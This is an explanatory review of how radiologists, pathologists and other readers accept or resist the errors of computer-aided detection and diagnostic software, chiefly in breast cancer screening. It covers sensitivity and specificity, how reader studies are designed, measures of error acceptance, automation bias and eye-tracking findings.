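# Reader experience and the acceptance of machine errors in computer-aided detection

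## How computer-aided detection works and who reads with it

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a medical image where disease may be, to help the reader, the person who interprets the image. Most readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in imaging, but in some countries radiographers (whose main job is taking the images) and other clinicians also read after extra training. The software misses some disease and marks a good deal of healthy tissue. For more than twenty years, researchers have run experiments on how readers respond to these errors and whether experience or skill makes readers less likely to be misled by the software. Breast screening is the main setting for this work.

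### Breast screening and the recall decision

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women with no known cancer to find the disease early. England invites women from the age of 50 up to 71 every three years. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes the routine at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, which invites women from 40 to 74 every two years. A standard examination produces four X-ray images, called mammograms, which show each breast from above and at an angle from the side. Readers look for masses, calcifications (specks of calcium), places where something has pulled the tissue out of shape, and dense patches in one breast that have no counterpart in the other. Any of these can be harmless. At this stage the reader decides only whether to recall the woman for further tests.

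For the great majority of women, the right decision is not to recall them. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives a typical rate of about 5 per 1,000 for European programmes that screen every two years. English readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, which would include around 45 cancers at the English rate.

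Two measures describe how well a reader performs: sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases the reader passes. In *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) calculated both for 1.8 million ordinary digital mammograms from US clinics between 2011 and 2018. They used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with breast cancer in the following 12 months.

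| Examinations | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 9,822 | 179,730 | 189,552 |
| Not recalled | 1,390 | 1,652,649 | 1,654,039 |
| Total | 11,212 | 1,832,379 | 1,843,591 |

Sensitivity, from the first column, is 9,822 / 11,212, or 87.6%. Specificity, from the second, is 1,652,649 / 1,832,379, or 90.2%. Healthy examinations outnumber cancers by more than 160 to 1 here, so even a 10% error rate among them produces many false alarms, and only about one recall in 19 led to a cancer diagnosis. A reader can always raise sensitivity by recalling more women, but this lowers specificity, so neither figure is very informative without the other. Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait before they count the missed cancers. Swedish figures tend to look worse than American ones partly because the Swedish follow-up lasts two years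 and picks up more missed cancers, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out.

Radiologists in the United States record their judgement on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), and many experiments in other countries use it or a similar scale. The categories below follow the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | What happens next |
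|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not applicable | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another look, usually at six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue sample |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Tissue sample |
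| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

Category 4 covers such a wide range of cancer probabilities that radiologists split it into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C (above 50%). The most important boundary for experiments is between categories 2 and 3. Researchers commonly treat a rating of 3 or higher as a recall, while a woman with a lower rating waits until her next screening invitation.

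### What the software shows

The first approved product, the R2 ImageChecker M1000, is a fair example of older CAD, the products that came before deep learning. As *Expanding Horizons* describes it, a laser scanner turned the film into a digital image, which two algorithms searched in parallel. One looked for calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set threshold. The other looked for masses, defined as larger objects with lines radiating from the centre and a change of brightness at the border. The four views took about six minutes. The software placed a prompt, a mark that draws the reader's attention, wherever an algorithm found a match.

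Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues stress in *Computer Aided Detection* that the reader still has to classify whatever lies under a prompt and decide about recall. They cite a sensitivity of up to 90% for the ImageChecker, and an average of 2.06 prompts per case in one study. At that rate, screening a thousand women produces about two thousand prompts, and perhaps nine of those women have cancer, so the reader has to dismiss nearly all the prompts.

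The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker in 1998. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began paying for CAD in 2001, then raised the payment and extended it to diagnostic examinations in 2002. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that use rose from 5% of US digital screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Meanwhile, large studies of everyday practice found little or no gain in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes this to the one or two false prompts that the products placed on an average case. Older CAD relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. Deep learning networks instead learn the features from labelled images, and from 2012 onwards they clearly outperformed the older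 approach in image recognition generally. Mammography products based on deep learning followed, and some clinics in the United States and Hungary now use them, as does the screening programme of the Danish Capital Region.

Current tools still place prompts, but they add a suspicion score. Lunit's Insight MMG, which Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested, scores each suspicious spot from 0 to 100 and gives the whole examination the highest of these scores. Another widely used product, Transpara, grades examinations from 1 to 10. Some tools even suggest a BI-RADS category. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, show an ultrasound image of a lesion that commercial software rated BI-RADS 4A and a biopsy confirmed as cancer. Under their recommendations, written for the European Society of Breast Imaging, all such output is optional advice, which a radiologist may overrule without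 explaining why in the report.

A score becomes a yes or a no only when someone sets a threshold, so whether the software is wrong about a particular woman depends partly on that setting. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a threshold of 40, which was chosen in earlier work to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Their display showed prompts for scores of 10 and above, so a cancer with a score of 35 would be marked on the display but still count as negative. Vendors may also offer several thresholds. The product that de Vries, Lip and colleagues tested in Aberdeen in the GEMINI study (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026) came with four. At the one they used live, the software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 4.5% for the human readers.

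### Ways of combining reader and machine

How the software is used depends on how many people read each mammogram. In the United States, one person usually does. The European standard is double reading with arbitration, in which two people read the same images and a third person or a group decides if they disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers nearly 1.2 million women at 46 English centres, where the readers were radiologists, specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians. Thirteen centres sent disagreements to a third reader, and 33 settled them by consensus among two or more readers. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, to limit recalls. Arbitration seems to lower recall rates with minimal loss of detected cancers, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The two readings are not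 always independent, though, because British reporting systems let the second reader see the first reader's decision.

With older CAD, the FDA required readers to interpret the images before seeing the marks. The reader forms a judgement, switches on the prompts, checks whether they point to anything overlooked, and revises the judgement if necessary. The software cannot influence the initial judgement, provided the reader commits to it before switching on the prompts. Many current tools make the marks and scores available from the start of the reading, either on the screen with the images or a click away. This saves a step, but it allows the software to influence the reader's initial judgement. The output can also come first, so that the reader knows the score or suggested category before looking at the images.

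Software can also sort the cases. The Swedish MASAI trial used Transpara scores to decide how many people would read each mammogram and whether they would see the software's marks. According to Sossavi and colleagues, cases with scores of 1 to 7 went to one reader without marks, those with 8 or 9 to one reader with marks, and those with 10 to two readers with marks. Other schemes, mostly tested on old records, remove the lowest-scoring cases from human reading (between 20% and 70% of examinations, depending on the scheme), and some automatically recall women with the highest scores. Readers can learn something from the sorting even when the screen shows no marks, because they know when they are reading the high-risk cases.

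In a double-reading programme, the software can replace one of the two human readers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes two versions. In the first, the software's output counts as the second reading whenever it agrees with the first reader's decision, whether that is to recall the woman or not. In the second, it counts only when both decide against recall. In both versions, a second human reads the remaining cases, as in ordinary double reading. A cheaper variant has no arbitration and recalls any woman flagged by either the reader or the software, which tends to increase recalls.

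GEMINI used the software in addition to two human readers. The researchers released its output only after the humans had finished, and only for the 1,345 women whom the software had flagged and the humans had not recalled. Readers then looked at those cases again and recalled 55 of the women. In this design, the software's output cannot influence the original readings or lead a reader to decide against a recall. It can do both when readers see it on every case.

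### Reader studies and live screening

Most of what researchers know about readers and machine errors comes from reader studies, experiments in which readers interpret a fixed set of cases with known outcomes. One of the larger studies tested the ImageChecker for the British health service. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, recruited 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. All 50 read the same 180 cases twice, once with a sheet of prompts and once without, in random order. Sixty of the cases were cancers. Screening had caught 40 of them and missed the other 20, which came to light before the next screening round.

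A third of the women in that set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in practice. This is an enriched test set, one with far more disease, or far more machine errors, than readers normally meet. Enrichment reduces the number of readings a study needs. At the English rate, it would take about 6,700 mammograms to include 60 cancers, and 50 readers going through those twice would have to make some 670,000 readings instead of 18,000. Machine errors on cancers are rarer still. If the software marks 90% of cancers, it fails to mark a cancer in about one in 1,100 women, so researchers who want to study many such cases have to select them. The choice of cases can also favour the software. Taylor and colleagues built a second set of 120 cases, including 44 cancers, all previously missed by a human reader, and gave preference to cancers that the ImageChecker had prompted.

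Enriching a test set with cancer cases changes how people read it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists reread 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In live screening, the original readers had achieved a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98% on these cases. The study radiologists, working without AI, had a higher sensitivity of 81% but a lower specificity of 67%. Nobody had told them how much cancer the set contained, but the researchers think they gradually noticed there was a lot and became more willing to flag things. That is plausible, but the study radiologists were also different people, they had no earlier mammograms or patient histories to consult, and their decisions would not send any woman for tests.

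The setting also affects how the software compares with human readers. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a systematic review that compared the two by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy case. In reader studies of digital mammograms, AI scored 0.87 and the human readers 0.81. In comparisons with the original readings of consecutively screened women, AI did about as well as the humans.

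Live screening avoids these distortions, but some studies of screening populations are not live. Nine of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed ran the software over old records and calculated what some combination of reader and machine would have decided. The readers whose decisions were recorded never saw the software's output, so the calculation cannot show how they would have reacted to it. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in the simulated part of GEMINI.

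A randomised trial such as MASAI records the decisions readers make in practice when they use the software. But each woman is assigned to only one kind of reading, so when a reader in the AI group misses a cancer, the trial cannot show whether that reader would have caught it without the software. Reader studies come closer to answering this because the same person can read the same case both ways, usually several weeks apart so that they forget it.

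## What counts as accepting a machine's error

A reader accepts a machine error when they make a wrong decision that matches the machine's wrong output and that they would not have made without seeing it. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the software also left unmarked, they may have missed it because there was no prompt, or because it was hard to see. Only the first is acceptance, but the final decision is the same in both. Researchers therefore have to estimate the unaided decision, either from the same person's reading of the case on another occasion or from comparable readers who do not see the output.

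### Agreement and acceptance in a lung pathology study

Readers can agree with a wrong machine far more often than they accept its error. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested software that suggests a diagnosis from digital slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the suggestion and once without, four weeks apart. Half of the pathologists started with the software. Depending on the case, they decided whether a tumour was benign or malignant, whether it had started in the lung or spread there, which of two common types of lung cancer it was, or which organ it had come from. Across the 5,264 pairs of readings, accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it.

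The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 assisted readings (15 cases, each read by eight pathologists). In 93 of these (77.5%), the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. The paper calls this adopting the prediction, but its definition requires only that the two diagnoses match. Guo and colleagues also counted a narrower outcome, "strict erroneous-AI adoption harm", which also requires that the same pathologist diagnosed the case correctly without the software. Only 12 of the 93 readings met this definition. In the other 81, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was wrong too.

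The software mostly failed on cases that people also find hard. The pathologists' unaided diagnoses were right in 34 of the 120 readings (28%) where the software's prediction was wrong, compared with about 85% where it was correct. With the software, they kept 22 of those 34 correct diagnoses and changed 12 to wrong ones. They also corrected four diagnoses that had been wrong, so errors on these cases rose from 86 to 94.

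Even the figure of 12 is only an estimate, because it compares two separate readings. Half the pathologists saw the prediction first and read unaided a month later, so for them a "change" from correct to incorrect means that the incorrect diagnosis came first. Pathologists also sometimes diagnose the same case differently on two readings. Across the whole study, 32 correct unaided diagnoses were paired with an incorrect assisted one. The software's prediction was right in 20 of these pairs, so the pathologist cannot have been copying it.

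The strict definition could also miss some acceptance when a task has more than two possible answers. With only two, a pathologist who is wrong unaided has already given the machine's wrong answer. In the organ-of-origin task, the tumour could come from the lung, bowel, breast, kidney or liver, so a pathologist might wrongly say breast unaided and then accept the software's wrong answer of kidney. Forty-five readings in this task matched the wrong prediction after a wrong unaided diagnosis, and some of them may have been acceptance of this kind.

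### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers measure acceptance in at least three ways, each of which uses only the cases the machine got wrong:

- The agreement rate is the share of these cases in which the reader's aided decision matches the wrong output.
- The switch rate covers only the cases that the reader got right unaided. It is the share of them in which the aided decision matches the wrong output.
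- The excess error rate is the reader's error rate with the machine minus the error rate without it.

Suppose two readers make yes-or-no decisions on the same 100 cases, all of which the machine got wrong. The counts below are hypothetical.

| Unaided decision | Aided decision | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 6 |
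| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 54 |

With only two possible answers, every wrong decision matches the machine's, which keeps the formulas simple.

| Measure | Formula | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Aided errors / all cases | 40 / 100 = 40% | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Switch rate | Right-to-wrong changes / cases right unaided | 24 / 80 = 30% | 16 / 40 = 40% |
| Excess error rate | (Aided errors − unaided errors) / all cases | (40 − 20) / 100 = 20 points | (70 − 60) / 100 = 10 points |

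The machine adds twice as many errors to Reader A's results as to Reader B's, although Reader B looks easier to mislead on the agreement rate and the switch rate. For yes-or-no decisions, the agreement rate is the unaided error rate plus the excess error rate, so most of Reader B's 70% is errors that B makes even without the machine. Reader A switches away from a smaller share of correct decisions, but makes twice as many correct decisions unaided.

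The switch rate also includes changes caused by ordinary inconsistency. Someone who reads a set of hard cases twice without the machine will get some right the first time and wrong the second. If the chance of getting each case right stays the same, roughly as many decisions should change from wrong to right. These changes tend to cancel out in the excess error rate, but they inflate the switch rate. A second unaided reading would show how much inconsistency to expect.

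The four tasks in the lung study show the same kind of disagreement with real counts.

| Task | Readings with a wrong prediction | Matched the wrong prediction | Switched, out of those right unaided | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started in the lung or spread there | 24 | 11 (46%) | 5 of 16 | +3 |
| Benign or malignant | 16 | 12 (75%) | 0 of 3 | −1 |
| Type of lung cancer | 24 | 22 (92%) | 4 of 6 | +4 |
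| Organ of origin | 56 | 48 (86%) | 3 of 9 | +2 |
| All tasks | 120 | 93 (78%) | 12 of 34 | +8 |

The pathologists agreed with wrong predictions more often when judging whether a tumour was benign than when judging whether it had spread from elsewhere. But when judging whether a tumour was benign, they never gave up a correct diagnosis to agree with a wrong prediction, and they made slightly fewer errors with the software than without it. The rows for these two tasks are based on two and three cases respectively, so they are weak evidence about the tasks.

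Percentages also depend heavily on the denominator. The 12 switches are 0.2% of all assisted readings, 10% of those with a wrong prediction, and 35% of those with a wrong prediction in which the pathologist's own diagnosis had been correct. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. That could be a low or a high rate of switching, depending on how often the advice was wrong.

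In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Kate Goddard systematically reviewed 74 studies, mostly from healthcare and aviation, and compared how they measured the acceptance of machine errors. Goddard considers switches from a correct to an incorrect decision the clearest measure of undue influence, because the people who agree with a machine's error can include some who had already made the same error themselves. But the studies that reported switches often did so incidentally and without a control group, so Goddard could not pool their results.

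Goddard pooled four studies that compared people who received wrong computer advice with people who received none. Three involved doctors reading heart traces, and one involved nurses checking drug orders. With wrong advice, 54% of decisions were wrong, compared with 42% with no advice. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). On these figures, about four in five of the errors made with wrong advice would have happened anyway. The advice still had a substantial effect, but an agreement rate would have greatly exaggerated it.

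### Omission and commission errors

A reader makes an omission error by missing something, such as a cancer, because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error by acting on something the machine wrongly flagged, for example by recalling a healthy woman. In screening, omission errors lower sensitivity and commission errors lower specificity.

The distinction comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and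 map were always correct.

The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid, an excess error rate of about 38 percentage points over unaided performance. The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. There is no unaided rate to compare with this figure, because students without the aid received no such instructions. It is an agreement rate, although a student who was watching the gauges would have had little reason to press the button. A comparison is easier in mammography because readers also recall healthy women when working without software.

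Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about cockpit design. But the students were not pilots, and those with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events for which the aid was right, more than they lost on the other events.

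The same remedy does not always reduce both omission and commission errors. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some of them about both types of error and how to avoid them. Those students followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the warning had no detectable effect on omission errors. Neither type is consistently more common. Goddard cites two studies by Skitka's group that found more commission than omission errors, and an earlier aviation study that found an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors.

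Some modern outputs blur the distinction. If software labels a malignant tumour "benign", a pathologist who accepts the label misses a cancer, as in an omission error, but does so by following an explicit statement. The same is true of a very low suspicion score on a mammogram that contains cancer. Naming the wrong type of lung cancer is neither a miss nor a false alarm. Studies of such outputs are more informative if they report which wrong answer the machine gave and how the reader responded.

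### Automation bias and anchoring

Acceptance describes what happened to a decision. Automation bias, a tendency to give the machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, is one possible explanation for it. An older definition of automation bias, by Mosier and colleagues, puts more emphasis on effort. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their description of people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reader might fit only one of these definitions, either by studying an image thoroughly and still deferring too much to the software, or by hardly looking at the image because the software has an excellent record.

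Researchers also often speak of complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that calling users complacent blames them. In their own work on mammography, the software seemed to affect even readers who said they distrusted it. The students in Skitka's study did not overrate their aid either, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

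Anchoring is the pull that a number or suggestion exerts on a judgement. It is easiest to see when a reader records a first judgement, looks at the machine's output and then revises towards it. The size of the shift is

weight on the machine = (final rating − first rating) / (machine's rating − first rating)

If a reader first rates a case 20 out of 100 for suspicion, sees a machine score of 80 and settles on 50, the reader has moved 30 of the 60 points towards the score, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the reader ignored the score, and 1 means that the reader adopted it entirely. Moving towards the score can be reasonable, because the score contains information. It is automation bias only if the weight is larger than the machine's reliability justifies.

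A shift in rating also does not always change the decision. A reader who moves from BI-RADS 4A to 4B still recalls the woman, while one who moves from 2 to 3 usually changes a pass to a recall. If the software suggested 5, an experiment that counts only exact matches with the machine would miss the move from 2 to 3. When the output is on the screen from the start, as in the lung study, there is no first judgement from which to measure a shift. Researchers can still compare aided and unaided decisions, but they cannot tell whether the reader abandoned an opinion or never formed one independently.

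### When following the machine is reasonable

In 831 readings in the lung study, either the unaided pathologist or the software was right, but not both. The software was right in 797 of them (96%). A pathologist who knew this and had no other way of telling which was right should have sided with the software every time. Copying every prediction would have reproduced all of the software's errors, but accuracy would have been 97.7% rather than the 91.7% that the pathologists achieved. The pathologists made 344 of their remaining errors by departing from correct predictions and 94 in cases where the prediction was wrong.

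The pathologists did not know how accurate the software had been, and they received no feedback that would have let them find out. Even so, they were somewhat selective. They switched from a wrong diagnosis to the software's correct one in 473 of 797 readings (59%), and from a correct diagnosis to its wrong one in 12 of 34 (35%). If they had followed the software blindly, they would have switched equally often in both situations. The 35% figure comes from at most 15 cases, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the overall pattern looks more like underuse of the software than overuse.

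Alberdi and colleagues use the term "normative reliance" for rational use of a good tool that still leads to shared errors. A reader who has learned that the software marks most cancers may reasonably search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or want stronger evidence before recalling a woman when the software gives no prompt. How far this is justified depends on how common cancer is and how often the software misses it. A test can also mislead readers about how reliable the software is. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Cologne mammography experiment in which the first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

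To show bias, researchers need evidence that readers gave the machine too much weight given what they could have known. Skitka's simulator experiment nearly provides this. The gauges were always right and were on the same screen as the joystick task, and students without the aid watched them while doing that task. Students with the aid did no better at the task, so the attention they withdrew from the gauges did not improve it. The experiment could not show whether they looked at the gauges and disregarded them or did not look.

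Skitka tested this by giving 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally chose the more reliable one. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the simulator errors came from a failure to check. The results fit that explanation, although reading two stated percentages is much easier than monitoring gauges while flying.

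A radiologist can check the software's output only against the image it analysed, not against an infallible gauge. For a convincing test, researchers would therefore need to record the reader's judgement and confidence before showing the output, and tell the reader how often the software is wrong on similar cases. They could then work out how much the reader's assessment should have changed and compare that with how much it did, for both correct and wrong outputs. Recording eye movements would help with omission errors, since it could show whether the reader looked at the cancer. Presenting the same suggestion to some readers as a colleague's opinion would also help, because readers who give equal weight to both may be too easily swayed by advice in general, rather than by machines in particular.

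## How a finding missed by the machine comes to be missed by the reader

When software fails to mark a cancer, the reader can still find it in the image. Experiments with older and current software suggest that readers do so less often when they can see that the software has marked nothing there. This is false-negative propagation, in which the software's miss leads the reader to miss the same cancer.

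### An experiment with cancers that older CAD missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, set out to estimate how often readers go wrong when the software has missed a cancer. The UK trial of the ImageChecker by Taylor and colleagues had produced too few such cases, so Alberdi and colleagues put together a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, placing no prompts on nine and prompts only in the wrong places on the other 11.

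Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set with the prompts available. The researchers did not tell them that the software would do much worse than before. They disguised the change by giving the new set the same number of cases as each trial set, and nearly as many correctly marked cancers.

These readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for aided reading in the trial. Either the missing prompts had misled them or the new cancers were unusually hard to see. The researchers had not planned an unaided comparison, so they recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without prompts.

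| Cases | Number of cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| No cancer, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

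Both explanations were partly right. The cancers were hard even for the unaided readers, whose sensitivity was 68%, but these readers still did clearly better than the readers with CAD. The gap was widest for the cancers CAD had not marked, where the error rate was 25 percentage points higher among readers with CAD.

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was. From their comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram, including four that CAD had not marked. When these six cancers were excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. For the wrongly marked cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences were still statistically significant, but the comparison for unmarked cancers included only five cases.

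Two of the six "invisible" cancers were recalled by some of the 19 unaided readers (six for one, four for the other) but by none of the 20 readers with CAD. Those unaided readers may have been reacting to something harmless elsewhere in the image, since a reader can recall a woman with cancer without detecting the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the paper reports from the UK trial and found that about 13.5% of recalls for the less obvious cancers were for a feature other than the cancer. This happened equally often with and without CAD.

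A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer of the healthy women, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. This looks like a general reluctance to recall, which might have come from the readers themselves rather than the missing prompts. If the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers roughly measures this reluctance, the missing prompts would account for about 16 of the 25 points. This estimate is crude because the correctly marked cancers were easier and left less room for a difference.

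Ten of the readers who had used CAD filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The software had missed two thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with between a quarter and a third in the trial, but four of the ten thought the proportion was the same. Eight thought the cases were no harder than before. Five found the prompts more useful because fewer were distracting.

These readers may have done worse because of what they had learned in the trial. Each set in the trial had contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that an unmarked mammogram was usually healthy. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer.

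A better way to isolate the effect of a prompt is to change the prompts and keep the images the same. Zheng and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read the same digitised mammograms under five conditions, one without prompts and four with prompts that differed in their rates of missed cancers and false marks. According to a handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, the radiologists missed more cancers in unprompted areas when the prompts were less accurate. The difficulty of the cancers cannot easily explain this, because the researchers decided which ones to mark.

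The same chapter describes a larger study by Taplin and colleagues (2006), in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, their sensitivity rose for visible cancers that had a prompt and fell for visible cancers that did not.

### Current software and eye tracking

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested whether deep learning software has the same effect and recorded readers' eye movements. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit's software, which showed prompts for scores of 10 and above. The set contained 40 cancers, 14 of which the software had missed, and 20 healthy cases, 14 of which had false prompts.

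On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they recalled fewer healthy women despite the false prompts.

The scores may explain the second result, which seems strange at first. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of the healthy cases, with three prompts scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did so with it. The threshold for showing a prompt was so low that a prompt could come with a reassuring score. Readers who already found the image suspicious may have taken a score of 35 as a reason to let it go. Unaided specificity was 21%, so most of these images did look suspicious to people.

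The readers always did the unaided round first, which makes both results harder to interpret. If they had simply become more reluctant to recall by the second round, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity risen, with or without the software. However, the journal article, as quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), reports that gaze changed only in cases where the software was wrong. This counts against reluctance as the whole explanation, because a general change between rounds should have affected the other cases too.

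The changes in gaze were very small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, a typical fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Hall both report them for the false alarms.

Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. They may be right, but over 25 seconds, the median reading time for a mammogram without visible prompts, the lower rate means about 11 fixations instead of nearly 12. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity by itself. An average over the whole reading also cannot show whether the lost fixation would have landed on the cancer.

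### Shortened search and reinterpretation

A missing prompt could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two main ways. The reader may take the lack of prompts as a sign that there is little to find, search less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or the reader may notice the cancer, be unsure what it is, and treat the missing prompt as evidence that it is harmless.

Alberdi and colleagues add a variant of reinterpretation in which the reader never changes their mind. A reader who knows that the prompts are coming may provisionally dismiss a doubtful finding, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. Without CAD, they would have recalled the woman. This reader could follow the prescribed procedure exactly and still miss more unmarked cancers.

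The distinction matters for the instructions that readers receive. The ImageChecker label warned users not to dismiss a finding just because the software had not marked it. At best, this warning prevents reinterpretation, and it cannot help a reader who never noticed the finding.

The most direct evidence for reinterpretation comes from observing readers at work. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), observers spent about a month with readers in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Some readers cited the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. Prompts also tipped decisions towards recall. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that with the prompt the reader would probably recall her.

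The researchers found no evidence that readers paid less attention to unmarked images in either the trial or the 2004 experiment. But thinking aloud reveals reinterpretation much better than it reveals a shortened search, because readers cannot describe a cancer they have overlooked.

The paper reports from the trial seem to point the other way. Readers marked features on a diagram and rated how suspicious each one was, from 1 to 5. In 2008, Alberdi and colleagues analysed 34 cancerous features that had no correct prompt. With CAD, readers marked these features less often by 4.7 percentage points, and gave them a rating of 3 or more less often by 3.7 points. If readers had noticed the features as often as before and merely downgraded them, ratings of 1 and 2 should have become more common, but they fell by about one point. This suggests that readers overlooked some of the features. However,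 the instructions were to mark only features that might indicate cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who noticed a feature and dismissed it may have left no mark.

A 2025 Dutch study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, gives better evidence that AI narrows the search. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists from ten institutions as they read 150 mammograms with and without the Transpara software. Half the mammograms were from women with cancer.

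| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of breast area on or near a fixation | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | Yes |
| Time until first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | No |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (p = 0.06) |
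| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |

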